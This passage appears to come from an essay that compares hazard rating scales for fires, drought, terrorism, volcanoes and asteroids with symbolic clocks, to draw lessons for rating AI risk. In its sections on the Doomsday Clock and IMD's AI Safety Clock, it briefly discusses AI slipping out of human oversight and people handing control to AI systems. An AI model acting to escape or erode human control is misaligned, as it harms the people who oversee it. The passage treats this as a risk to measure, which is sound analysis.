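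Researchers then held focus groups in 48 places. When participants thought two levels called for the same behaviour, they typically merged them. Most wanted a four-level scale from "low" to "extreme". The agencies adopted four levels but dropped the name "low" and kept "catastrophic" at the top, although more people in a later survey had preferred "extreme".

The misunderstanding about likelihood matters because the Australian rating deliberately leaves likelihood out. According to the South Australian Country Fire Service's *Australian Fire Danger Ratings*, the rating indicates how dangerous a bushfire could be if one occurred, not how likely one is. It therefore covers only the size part of hazard, while the American levels also cover likelihood because they include the chance of ignition.

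### Did the Australian change help?

The forecasts also improved. *Live trial performance of the Australian Fire Danger Rating System*, by Grootemaat, Matthews and colleagues, reports a test of the prototype during the 2017–18 fire season. Experts examined 336 wildfires and planned burns and judged which level each had reached, which they could do only because the new levels had written definitions. The prototype's forecast matched their judgment 56 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for the old indices. When it was wrong, it tended to rate the danger too high. These figures depend on expert opinion, but this is still a stronger test than most ratings get, because the experts could see what each fire had done.

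Other researchers have judged the system by how well it forecasts fires, which it isn't designed to do. According to Scoop's press release *AI Tool Predicts Wildfire Danger Faster Than Current Systems*, a machine-learning model beat the Fire Behaviour Index by 10 to 30 per cent in forecasting tests around Brisbane, Hobart and the Sunshine Coast and detected more fire events in advance. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to send crews. But the index estimates how a fire would behave, so a high rating isn't wrong just because no fire occurs.

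Evidence about the public is weaker. About a year after the launch, the motoring club and insurer RACQ surveyed 399 people in Queensland. Its *Queenslanders urged to understand their bushfire risk* reports that 60 per cent could not match all the colours to their levels. About 52 per cent knew how to respond to yellow ("high"), and fewer than half knew what orange meant. The results show that cutting the number of levels wasn't enough to make the levels familiar. They can't show whether understanding rose or fell, because the 2018 survey asked different questions.

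Trust may be a smaller problem. In an honours thesis, *Trust but Verify*, Jones (2024) found high trust in the new ratings among residents on Canberra's western edge. Trust in the local fire agency mattered most. People who had been through bushfires were more likely to check the rating against their own judgment, while those with less experience relied more on the agency's reputation. Hardly anyone has experienced a severe AI incident, so trust in an AI rating would depend even more on who issued it.

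The new ratings had their most severe test on 9 January 2026, when parts of Victoria had catastrophic conditions. That summer's fires burned more than 440,000 hectares, about as much as in 2009, destroyed 451 homes and killed one person. In his foreword to Parliament of Victoria's *The 2026 summer fires across Victoria* (2026), the inquiry's chair credits firefighters, the state's emergency app and advice to leave early, among other things. The ratings were one part of that effort, and fires in different places threaten different numbers of people, so the death toll can't be used to measure how much the ratings contributed.

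Changing the scale created work for other organisations whose rules depended on the old levels. AFAC's *AFDRS projects* describes a project on the regulatory and operational effects for utilities, which the national council of fire agencies ran after the first fire season. If an AI rating had triggers attached, its issuer would cause the same problem whenever it redefined a level.

### Should fire agencies also publish predictions?

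Once a fire is burning, agencies can simulate where it will spread as well as rate the day's danger, because they know where the fire is, what lies in front of it and which way the wind is expected to blow. *National Fire Danger Rating System*, a guide from a local US fire district, similarly distinguishes fire danger, which describes the potential over a large area, from fire behaviour, which concerns an existing fire at a given time and place.

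Australian agencies have long used maps of predicted fire spread internally. During the "Black Summer" of 2019–20, several agencies in the south-east published some of these maps for the first time. In *Putting predictions in public*, Miller, Neale and colleagues (2025) asked people who make and use the maps whether agencies should do so again. They interviewed 44 professionals for 60 to 90 minutes each between July and October 2022. Half worked in public information, a quarter in prediction and a quarter in the command of firefighting operations. The interviewees came from the federal government and every state and territory, but they were not a random sample, because the fire agencies' national council helped the researchers select them.

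Nobody flatly opposed publishing the maps. Almost everyone expected them to make people more aware of the danger, and many thought this would lead to better and earlier decisions. One recalled showing a map at a community meeting and seeing people who had planned to stay decide to leave. Pictures could also reach tourists, young people and people who struggle with written English. Some hoped that accurate maps would strengthen trust in the agencies. But the most common condition was that agencies should reserve the maps for the most damaging fires on the worst days, so that people would not get used to them and stop paying attention.

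The professionals worried about how people would read a line on a map. Someone whose house lay just outside the predicted area might think it was safe, and others might follow a map that had circulated on social media for hours after the wind had changed. Analysts learn to take these predictions "seriously not literally", but the interviewees doubted that the public would.

The maps themselves make this worse. Agencies often use them to prepare for unlikely but very damaging outcomes, so many show fires that spread much further than the real ones. That is sensible planning within an agency, but a resident who sees the map and then no fire may conclude that the agency got it wrong. Several interviewees feared that this would damage trust in later warnings. (The later section on how people respond to ratings covers whether false alarms really have that effect.) Rating a day as extreme carries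 less of this risk because the rating doesn't predict where a fire will go.

Interviewees also mentioned lawsuits, political pressure from industries such as tourism, and too few trained analysts. But one pointed out that withholding a map could be hard to defend, because a coroner might ask why an agency had relied on a prediction and never shown it to the people in the fire's path. Miller and colleagues note that Australian agencies have considerable legal protection, and suspect that talk of lawsuits partly reflects the agencies' fear for their reputation.

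Several of the professionals said that agency staff had trouble understanding the new danger ratings, but the interviews took place around the launch, when confusion was to be expected.

*Predictions in public* (Dootson, McKay and colleagues, 2025), a later survey from the same research programme, tested how the public understands prediction maps by showing 3,190 people one of 44 maps of an imaginary bushfire in Western Australia. About 92 per cent said they would look for a prediction map in a real fire. When asked what such a map shows, 77 per cent chose where the fire will go, but 55 per cent also chose where people must evacuate, which is not the same thing. People who felt they knew too little about bushfires were more likely to believe a 24-hour prediction, even though a fire can change a great deal in that time. The prediction maps did not seem to make people feel more uncertain than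 ordinary warning maps did, which had been one of the agencies' concerns. However, people were more likely to use the ordinary warning map to find out what to do next.

Fire agencies can use both ratings and predictions. A rating can cover every day of the season, including days without a fire. A prediction becomes useful once a fire has started and analysts know where it is. For AI, the closest equivalent might be forecasting how a known attack will spread, which is far easier than predicting next year's attack.

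### The US Drought Monitor

Drought develops too slowly for a daily rating, and its exact start can't be determined. The US Drought Monitor has published a national map every Thursday since 1999. The National Drought Mitigation Center at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, the Department of Agriculture and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration produce it jointly. The map's levels correspond to percentiles, and a low percentile means conditions are drier than usual for that place and time of year.

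| Level | Name | Percentile range |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | Abnormally dry | 21–30 |
| D1 | Moderate drought | 11–20 |
| D2 | Severe drought | 6–10 |
| D3 | Extreme drought | 3–5 |
| D4 | Exceptional drought | 0–2 |

A county's soil moisture falls in the D3 range if it is lower this week than in 96 of 100 comparable weeks. D0 marks places that are drying out or still recovering from drought, and doesn't itself count as drought.

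To choose a drought level, the mapmaker compares rainfall over periods from a month to several years with soil moisture, river flow, snow, reservoir levels and satellite images of vegetation. These measurements often disagree, and no single one determines the level. Suppose that in July a farming county's rainfall over the past 90 days is at the 4th percentile, its soil moisture at the 8th, its river flow at the 12th and its rainfall over the past year at the 25th. Taken separately, these would indicate D3, D2, D1 and D0. Their average is about the 12th percentile, or D1. But crops depend on soil moisture, and if local farmers report withered maize, the mapmaker might reasonably choose D2.

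About a dozen specialists take turns as author of the drought map, usually for a week or two at a time. The author sends drafts to several hundred climatologists, hydrologists, agricultural advisers and other observers around the country, who suggest changes and send evidence. The author considers these and makes the final decision. Avalanche forecasters work in a similar way, but the drought map is published with its author's name.

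The levels also trigger federal aid. The Livestock Forage Disaster Program can pay ranchers when drought damages their grazing land. If any part of a county reaches D3 during the normal grazing period, eligible ranchers there can qualify for three monthly payments. D4 raises this to four, or five if it lasts at least four weeks. A single payment at D2 used to require eight consecutive weeks at that level, but Congress shortened this to four in 2025. The Department of Agriculture can also fast-track a disaster declaration for a county, which gives access to emergency loans. A county qualifies after eight consecutive weeks at D2 in the growing season, or as soon as any part of it reaches D3.

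### Objections to the Drought Monitor

One objection is that the map is subjective, because two authors with the same data could draw a boundary in different places and an outsider can't recalculate the result. Defenders reply that a formula would also involve judgment, since somebody has to decide how much reservoirs count compared with soil. The authors already consult automatic blends of the main indicators as a starting point, and they can account for things the blends miss, such as a well that has run dry. These are good reasons to keep a human author, but they don't make the decisions reproducible. Publishing the blend beside each week's map, with a reason for each large departure from it, would address more of the objection.

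The subjectivity matters more because money depends on the level. One corner of a county can qualify the whole county for payments, so moving a line by a few kilometres can be worth a lot to local ranchers. Ranchers and their representatives have a reason to press for a higher level, and some of the people who report on local conditions may benefit from one. Businesses that depend on visitors may prefer a lower level. The process offers some protection because authors rotate, many reviewers see the draft, and an author in Nebraska or Maryland gains nothing from a payment in Texas. Authors also expect evidence for requested changes. But an observer can send true reports of dry pastures and leave out the green ones, so the people with the most to gain can still influence which evidence the author sees.

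Climate change creates a more fundamental problem, because percentiles compare current conditions with past ones. In a region that is becoming drier, a comparison with the whole of the past century will put far more than 2 per cent of weeks in D4 ("exceptional" drought), and aid designed for rare disasters becomes routine. Comparing conditions only with the past 30 years would make D4 rare again, but the map would gradually stop showing a permanent loss of water.

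Some people prefer a recent baseline because they think drought should mean unusually dry for the present climate. Farmers, for example, have already adapted to some of the change and need to know when a season is worse than what they now plan for. Others prefer a long baseline, since getting used to less rain doesn't refill rivers and reservoirs. Each baseline suits different decisions. The Monitor partly avoids choosing between them by using several indicators with records of different lengths, but as a result a level may not mean quite the same thing in different places or decades.

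### Percentile scales and absolute scales

Unlike a percentile scale, which shows how unusual a condition is, the Keetch-Byram Drought Index measures an absolute amount. Fire managers use it alongside the American danger ratings. It runs from 0 to 800 and estimates how much rain, in hundredths of an inch, would saturate the soil again, so a value of 500 means five inches of rain in any climate.

Two weather stations that both report 500 today are equal on the absolute scale, but they can get different ratings if the classes are based on local percentiles. Suppose one is in a damp coastal forest, where only 2 per cent of past summer days have been that dry, and the other is on a dry inland plain, where 40 per cent have. The forest is then at the 98th percentile and the plain at the 60th. With breakpoints at the 90th and 97th percentiles, the forest gets the highest class and the plain falls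 below both breakpoints.

The percentile level is more useful to a fire chief on the coast, whose crews and residents have rarely faced such dry ground, while the absolute number better serves someone deciding which of the two places needs more rain.

Suppose the coast becomes drier over the next 30 years, until 15 per cent of summer days reach 500 or more. If managers recalculate the percentiles from those years alone, a reading of 500 will drop from the 98th percentile to the 85th, below both breakpoints. The sign at the forest entrance will show a lower level, even though the soil still needs five inches of rain. A percentile rating of AI capabilities could mislead people in the same way, because with rapid progress, capabilities that were extreme one year would be normal the next.

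## How have rating scales fared for terrorism, volcanoes and asteroids?

Avalanches and fires happen often enough for researchers to test the ratings, and neither snow nor dry grass reacts to a published level. Terrorists can read a threat level and change their plans, while large eruptions and asteroid impacts are too rare to test the ratings well. The American colour code for terrorism failed with the public because the level rarely came down where it mattered and gave people little to act on. Volcano levels are still in use, but scientists don't apply them mechanically. The asteroid scale has worked well, largely because astronomers can calculate the probability of a particular impact.

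### The American colour code

President George W. Bush created the Homeland Security Advisory System six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002) set five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). A higher level meant a greater risk of attack, based on both its probability and its gravity. Officials were to choose the level by judgment, not calculation, considering how credible the intelligence was, whether other sources corroborated it, how specific or imminent the threat was, and how bad the consequences could be. Each federal department also had to prepare protective measures for each level.

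In nine years, the national level was never green, blue or red. It began at yellow in March 2002 and rose to orange five times by the end of 2003, for 10 to 30 days each time. From 2004, officials raised the level only for particular sectors, such as financial firms in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington, or public transport after the London bombings of July 2005. In August 2006 they put flights from Britain to the United States at red for three days and all other flights at orange. More than four years later, the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still listed all flights at orange and the country at yellow. Its advice to everyone, to keep an emergency kit and stay vigilant, would have suited any level.

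Officials sometimes lowered the level because a worrying date had passed, such as the anniversary of the 2001 attacks. In November 2004 they lowered it for the financial firms because the buildings had gained permanent protection since August. A reader who saw only the colour couldn't tell whether the terrorists had lost interest or the buildings had become harder to attack.

In 2009 a task force of former officials, governors, mayors, police chiefs and business people reviewed the system. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records the findings as presented by co-chair Fran Townsend. The task force found that the colours had worked reasonably well for emergency services and other institutions, which knew roughly what each level required of them, but had done a poor job of giving the public useful and credible information.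 Members split evenly on whether to keep a graded scale, but agreed unanimously that one would need substantial reform. They suggested three levels instead of five, alerts for specific regions or industries, and advice on what people should do.

The task force also found that officials had no clear system for lowering the level after raising it. One council member complained that New York and Washington had in effect been at "permanent orange" since 2001, which made the level less meaningful. The level stayed high partly because officials are more likely to be blamed for lowering it a week before an attack than for leaving it high for another year. The task force wanted "guarded" to become the normal level, and wanted the Secretary of Homeland Security to explain the intelligence behind any decision to stay above it.

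Evidence about behaviour comes mainly from government agencies. The Transparency Policy Project describes a 2004 survey by Congress's audit office in which 16 of 24 federal agencies had learned of raised threat levels from the media before homeland security officials told them. The agencies also reported that going from yellow to orange changed little because their security was always high. This is a bad sign for a system whose levels were supposed to trigger protective measures, though it doesn't show how the public behaved. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* listed further problems, including vague warnings, a lack of specific protective measures and the cost of each change.

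### An alert that expires

The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colour-coded scale in 2011. Under the new system, as the Department of Homeland Security explained at the time, officials issue an alert only when they have credible information about a threat. They label the alert "imminent" if they expect an attack very soon and "elevated" if they have no specific information about the time or place. Where possible, the alert describes the likely target and what people can do. Each alert also has an expiry date, so it ends unless officials decide to extend it.

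But a system without a standing level can go years without issuing an alert. Grossman (2015), in a Stanford thesis, found that the new system had issued none since its launch and that neither system had effectively protected or reassured the public. The Department of Homeland Security later issued more general bulletins. Its *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (June 2025), for example, warned of a "heightened threat environment" because of the conflict with Iran, and was due to expire three months later. Such a bulletin is closer to a hazard rating than to an alert about a particular plot.

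The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and no new bulletin had appeared by the following day. In HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), the security consultant Charles Sowell argued that the absence of a bulletin was hard to justify. The system's website carried a notice saying the site had not been updated since 17 February because federal funding had lapsed. Without that notice, a visitor could have taken the lack of an alert to mean a lack of danger, whereas readers of an avalanche service notice when it misses a day.

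### The UK threat levels

The British scale also has five levels, but they describe only likelihood. According to MI5's *Terrorism threat levels*, an attack is "highly unlikely" at low, "possible, but not likely" at moderate, "likely" at substantial and "highly likely" at severe. Critical means an attack is highly likely in the near future. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre sets the national level independently of ministers. It rarely has reliable information about a specific plot, so it considers what terrorists can do, what they want and how active they have been. The centre is therefore assessing general conditions, although it words the result as a prediction.

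MI5 says the levels don't require any specific response from the public. Police and infrastructure operators mainly use them to decide how much protection to provide, and everyone else can see from them why guards are searching bags. This aim is modest, but it is more likely to be met than that of the American colours, which were meant to guide the whole population.

Since July 2019 the national level has moved only between substantial and severe. Some increases followed attacks. In November 2021 the centre raised the level the day after an incident in Liverpool, the second terrorist incident in a month, according to the government's announcement, *UK terrorism threat level raised to SEVERE*. It raised the level again on 30 April 2026, the day after a stabbing in Golders Green, London. Shropshire Fire and Rescue Service's *UK Terrorism Threat Level Raised to SEVERE* described that rise as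 precautionary and said there was no intelligence that an attack was imminent. The level was still severe in late September, according to the banner on Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026).

Raising a terrorism threat level after an attack can be reasonable even though everyone has already heard about the attack. Avalanche forecasters do much the same when they see fresh slides, and they are right to, because slides show that the snow is unstable. But one attack is weaker evidence about the next, because two attackers may have nothing in common, whereas neighbouring slopes have had the same storm.

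The UK levels are also nearly impossible to test. MI5 says that they concern the "near term" but doesn't define it. Suppose that "highly likely" meant an 80 per cent chance of an attack in any three months, and "likely" a 60 per cent chance. Between July 2019 and late September 2026, the level was severe ("highly likely") for about 14 months, or nearly five quarters. About four of those quarters should have included an attack if the centre's rating was right, and about three if "likely" was more accurate, which is too small a difference to judge the centre's calibration.

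As with avalanches, a warning can prevent the event that would have confirmed it, for instance when police respond by stopping a plot. Terrorists might also wait until the threat level falls. Similarly, companies could respond to an AI rating by fixing a weakness before it led to an incident, and malicious users could learn from the rating where safeguards were poor.

### Why volcanologists depart from the criteria

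Volcano observatories use alert levels to tell civil authorities how restless a volcano is. In 2006 the USGS replaced its observatories' local systems with one national scale: normal, advisory, watch and warning. In principle, the level follows the volcano's activity. Between 2007 and 2009 Carina Fearnley interviewed and observed staff at the five USGS volcano observatories, and some users of their warnings, to find out how the system worked in practice.

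*Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system* (Fearnley, 2011), a doctoral thesis, found that decisions to change the level depended on scientific uncertainty and on the social, economic and environmental consequences, as well as on volcanic activity. A swarm of small earthquakes may lead to an eruption or fade away, so a fixed number of earthquakes makes a poor rule. A higher level can also lead officials to close land or prepare an evacuation. Raising it too early could cost residents income and make them less willing to listen next time, while raising it too late could lead to deaths. Federal aid depends on the drought map's levels, so the people who make the drought map face a milder version of this problem. Anyone issuing an AI rating with triggers would face it too.

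A standard scale can also fit some volcanoes badly. In the American system, "watch" can mean that a volcano is growing more restless and might erupt, or that it is already erupting but poses only a limited hazard. By the time of Fearnley's fieldwork, Kilauea in Hawaii had been erupting almost continuously since 1983. The same word could therefore describe a familiar lava flow there and a long-quiet volcano that might be about to explode, even though people near the two would need very different advice.

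New Zealand adopted a single alert level system for all its volcanoes after a review in 2014. Potter, Scott and colleagues (2018), in *Challenges and Benefits of Standardising Early Warning*, drew on research with scientists and users of the warnings between 2010 and 2014. They concluded that too much standardisation can make a warning less relevant locally and restrict what people can decide in unusual situations, so they recommend basing specific decisions on more specific information than the alert level. They also found that a common system can help people act sooner, because those who recognise and trust a warning spend less time looking for confirmation. Whether this benefit outweighs the drawbacks is uncertain. Fearnley, McGuire and colleagues, in *Standardisation of the USGS Volcano Alert Level System (VALS)*, noted that hardly anyone had studied whether standardising a warning system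 makes it more effective.

*Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* (Papale) raises a more basic objection, that alert levels imply scientists can predict eruptions better than their knowledge of the volcano allows. A level that only described present unrest would avoid this problem, but officials want to know what the volcano will do next and are likely to read any level as a prediction.

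### The Torino scale and asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers have used the Torino scale since 1999 to rate possible asteroid impacts from 0 to 10, based on the probability of a collision and the energy it would release. ESA's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025) put asteroid 2024 YR4 at between 40 and 90 metres across. For the same density and speed, energy rises with the cube of diameter, so a 90-metre asteroid would release about 11 times as much energy as a 40-metre one, since (90/40)³ ≈ 11.

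An object reaches level 3 if it has at least a 1 per cent chance of hitting Earth and could cause localised destruction, or level 4 if it could devastate a region. The top three levels are for collisions that are certain, and differ only in the damage expected. Size also affects when an object drops to 0. Richard Binzel, who developed the scale, told Smithsonian magazine that objects smaller than about 100 metres do so when the chance of impact falls below 1 in 1,000. Like avalanche ratings, the scale leaves out exposure, since it does not consider whether the asteroid would hit a city or a desert.

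A telescope in Chile recorded the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Astronomers soon worked out that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032, and its rating on the Torino scale rose to 3.

| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | about 1.5% | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 3 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1 |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 |

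The 3.1 per cent figure was the highest impact probability NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). ESA calculated a peak of 2.8 per cent. The last figure in the table comes from the International Asteroid Warning Network's final notice, IAWN (2025). The network issues a notification when the chance of impact reaches 1 per cent.

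The probability rose before it fell because of the way astronomers narrow down an orbit. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day of the possible impact form a line 850,000 kilometres long, all equally likely. Earth, which is about 12,700 kilometres wide, covers 1.5 per cent of that line. If better observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, Earth covers 3.1 per cent. Once further observations shorten the line enough to exclude Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. Someone following the daily figures would have seen the probability double in February, although this pattern is common for an asteroid that is going to miss.

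The Torino level stayed at 3 while the odds doubled and halved. According to the level's official description, new observations will most likely return the object to 0. But as NPR (2025) reported, level 3 merits attention from the public and officials if the encounter is less than a decade away, as this one was. Live Science's *'Just the tip of the iceberg'* argued that the scale had got the outcome right all along, despite the attention given to the changing odds. That is fair, but one asteroid can't show whether 1 per cent is the right boundary.

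By the definitions used for avalanches, a Torino scale level is as much an event prediction as a rating. It applies to one object and one date, and it comes directly from a probability. Astronomers can do this because gravity determines the orbit and two agencies can calculate it separately. Nobody can predict an AI-enabled cyberattack this way, so an AI rating could copy the Torino scale's clear descriptions but not its method.

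### Rating the prevention required

*Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, adapts the idea for dangers whose probability nobody can calculate. It proposes six colours, from white to purple. If the probability of a catastrophe over the next 100 years is known, it determines the colour, with possible adjustments for severity and other factors. Otherwise, experts choose the colour according to how much prevention the danger requires. Turchin and Denkenberger rate AI red; synthetic biology, nanotechnology and full-scale nuclear war orange; natural pandemics, supervolcanoes and global warming yellow; and asteroids green.

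They argue that a statement such as "a 10 per cent chance of extinction" either misleads people or makes them reasonably sceptical, because nobody can measure the probability. It also leaves out when the disaster might happen and whether anything can prevent it. They argue that the right amount of prevention is often easier to agree on, because it doesn't depend much on the exact probability. Two experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5 and 40 per cent might both want a large international safety effort, so they could agree on a red rating without agreeing on the probability.

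The objection is that the colour then includes a policy judgment. Suppose two other experts agree about the danger from AI, but one thinks strict regulation would work and the other thinks it would do more harm than good. They could choose different colours, and a reader would wrongly conclude that they disagreed about the danger. Governments also need to know how serious a danger is before they decide how much to spend on it. If "red" already means that a large effort is necessary, it can't be independent evidence for making one.

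Australia's fire danger levels involve judgments about action, and Turchin and Denkenberger could reply that every warning scale does. But the Australian levels rest on a published index of fire behaviour, so someone who disagrees with the advice can still use the measurement. The colour scale offers no such measurement when the probability is unknown. Its issuer could partly make up for this by publishing the experts' view of the danger separately from the prevention they recommend.

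## What do symbolic clocks tell the public about risk?

Experts can publish their judgment of a danger even when nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe. Two organisations do this with clocks that show a time before midnight. The Doomsday Clock covers human-made threats to civilisation in general, and the newer AI Safety Clock covers only uncontrolled AI. Each shows whether the people who set it think the danger has grown. Neither has a published rule connecting the time to the evidence. The makers of both clocks say they aren't predicting anything, but readers can easily mistake the time left for a deadline. Still, the Doomsday Clock has held public attention for almost eighty years, whereas the American colour code for terrorism lasted only nine years.

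### How the Doomsday Clock gets its time

Veterans of the atomic bomb project helped found the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945. In 1947 the Bulletin turned its newsletter into a magazine and asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf for a cover. She first considered the symbol for uranium but drew a clock to convey the scientists' sense of urgency, according to the Q&A that TRANSCEND reposted. She chose seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye," according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

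The time became a measure of danger in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and the magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hand to three minutes. He consulted colleagues but made every change himself until he died in 1973. The Bulletin's directors then took over, and a Science and Security Board has set the clock since 2008, as the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts in the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear threats?*

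Daniel Holz, the physicist who chairs the board, described the process in early 2026 to Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about existential risks. Groups of experts write papers on their fields and present them to the whole board. The members discuss whether the past year has made things better or worse until they agree on a time. They also consult a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. Holz said "there's no math involved," although he is trying to develop an equation.

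| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Langsdorf's design |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War, cuts in nuclear weapons |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear tensions and climate change |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | The same dangers, plus online disinformation |
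| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Too little progress on the same threats |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Hostility between major powers, failing cooperation |

Sixteen of the clock's first 24 moves were towards midnight and eight were away from it, according to The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock*. All three moves since then have been towards midnight.

### How AI entered the reasoning

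The Bulletin's board began to consider climate change in 2007 and, according to The New York Review of Books, added AI in 2015. By January 2024, AI was one of four main sources of risk the Bulletin cited, according to The Conversation (2024). But the next month Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's chief executive, said of AI that "we're not yet convinced that it's existential".

In its 2026 statement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists treated AI mostly as something that makes other dangers worse. It warned that AI could help people design new pathogens and spread disinformation, and it called for talks between the United States, Russia and China about their military use of AI, especially in nuclear command and control. Shapira objected that the Bulletin had never explicitly acknowledged that humans might lose control of a superintelligent AI. Holz replied that the board does discuss this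 and that it is one reason for the growing concern, even if "we may not explicitly list it".

Holz himself estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of such a loss of control by 2050, with a lot of uncertainty, and added that he would probably have given a different number five years earlier. The clock shows none of this. Its four-second move in 2026 combined nuclear weapons, climate, biology and AI, and the board did not publish how much each contributed.

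A clock set once a year also doesn't reflect what happens between settings. In September 2026 Holz called AI an extremely urgent threat and compared its power to that of the atom, according to *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, but the clock still showed the time from January. Missing a crisis can matter more. The clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and its next move, in 1963, was away from midnight.

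### The AI Safety Clock

IMD, a Swiss business school, launched its clock in September 2024. Midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" becomes dangerous to humanity. By this IMD means autonomous systems that operate without human oversight and could cause significant harm. IMD's *AI Safety Clock* lists three dimensions:

- **Sophistication** is how well AI reasons and solves problems.
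- **Autonomy** is how far it can operate without human input.
- **Execution** is how much it can do in the world, through robots, weapons, infrastructure or social networks.

The dimensions reinforce each other. A sophisticated system might find a weakness in the financial markets, but it is more dangerous if it can exploit that weakness without asking anyone, which requires some way to trade.

IMD also assesses national laws, international agreements and AI companies' safety policies, and says that effective regulation could slow the clock or turn it back. Its software follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and experts add their judgment. But IMD doesn't publish how much weight it gives each factor, so outsiders can't work out how much new regulation would offset a given increase in autonomy.

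The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight. It moved to 26 in December 2024, 24 in February 2025 and 20 in September 2025. IMD (2025) attributed the September move, the largest so far, to the military use of AI and the spread of AI agents through large companies. In March 2026 the clock moved to 18 minutes, where it still stood in early September. IMD (2026) cited four leading models released within 25 days, agents built into ordinary office software, and the Pentagon's push for military AI. The announcement also discussed chip deals and job cuts, which are less obviously connected to losing control of AI.

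IMD says that it does not "claim to predict" uncontrolled AI, and compares trying to predict it to betting on a lottery that may have no tickets. It describes the clock as a signal of trends, which is a fair description of the inputs. These are present conditions, and they overlap with the capabilities, deployment and safeguards that a hazard rating would cover. But the clock looks like a countdown, and IMD has sometimes described it as one. Its *AI on the brink* (2024) begins with the clock "ticking down to a moment" when AI could slip beyond human control.

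A reader who takes the countdown literally can calculate a date for midnight. The clock moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months. At that rate, the remaining 18 minutes would last 18 ÷ (11/18), or about 29 months from March 2026, which puts midnight in the late summer of 2028. The clock format encourages this calculation, though IMD has made no such forecast and would presumably reject it.

### Faults that come from the clock face

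Replacing a symbolic clock with a hazard rating would answer criticisms of the clock image, but criticisms of the judgment behind it would apply equally to a badly made rating. If IMD kept all its inputs but published a level from 1 to 5 for each dimension, with a description of each level, nobody could calculate a date for midnight. Outsiders still wouldn't know how IMD had turned thousands of news items into a level. If IMD instead kept the clock but used careful measurements and published its weights, outsiders could check the result, but "18 minutes" would still look like a deadline.

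The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the image of a clock because it suggests a timetable, and a nuclear war has no scheduled date (summarised in Vaidyanathan, 2022, *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight*). The Scientific American essay *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of* (2018) argues that the image implies a prediction whatever the Bulletin intends. It notes that people search Google for what happens when the clock reaches midnight.

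The Doomsday Clock's keepers reply that it is a metaphor. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, then chair of the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, defended it in The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* by saying that he uses inexact analogies every day to explain subjects such as dark energy. In 1949 the Bulletin told Americans that it was not advising them to expect atomic bombs within a month or a year, but four years later it announced that "only a few more swings of the pendulum" would bring midnight for Western civilisation.

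Even sympathetic specialists have misread the clock. *tick tock goes the doomsday clock*, an article by Johnson, the director of a campaign against nuclear weapons, originally called it a "scientific probability". The published correction says that the Bulletin doesn't use scientific methods to determine its "prediction", which still wrongly treats the clock as a prediction.

Midnight also implies a sudden end. Wellerstein thinks this suits nuclear war reasonably well but not climate change, which will unfold over decades without a single final moment. AI could cause harm suddenly or gradually. A cyberattack could cut off a city's power in minutes, while people might hand over control to AI systems little by little, with no clear turning point.

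### A hand that stays near midnight

The New Statesman complained that the Doomsday Clock has never shown a time earlier than 17 minutes to midnight, and compared it to a scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. The magazine argued that an alert that is always red stops meaning anything. The American colour code drew the same complaint when New York and Washington seemed to be permanently at orange.

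Langsdorf started with a whole clock face for the Doomsday Clock but kept only the last 15 minutes of the hour, according to National Geographic's *The atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock is now 75*. In 1991, the board set the clock to 17 minutes to midnight, which put the hand outside the drawn dial. The clock thus used more than its full range between 1947 and 1991. Since 2018, it has stayed within the last two minutes, or about 13 per cent of the dial.

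As the remaining space shrinks, so do the steps. The first Soviet atomic test moved the hand by four minutes, while everything that happened in 2025 moved it by four seconds. If a second had a fixed meaning, the Soviet test would have mattered 60 times as much. Krauss acknowledged that the "real estate" was shrinking and said that people want some of it left before doomsday, so further moves would probably be smaller. Wellerstein warned that a clock counting in milliseconds would seem farcical. (A rating has the same problem if its designers leave no room at the top, which a later section covers.)

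Holz would say the hand is near midnight because the danger is that great. He may be right, and a warning system shouldn't lower its level just because people are tired of it. But a clock with a few seconds left has little room to show whether next year is slightly or much worse.

The two clocks also can't be compared. At 18 minutes, the AI Safety Clock is further from midnight than the Doomsday Clock has ever been, even in 1991, just after the Cold War. A reader who compared them might conclude that uncontrolled AI is a smaller worry than nuclear war was then, which neither organisation has claimed.

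### Faults in the judgment behind the time

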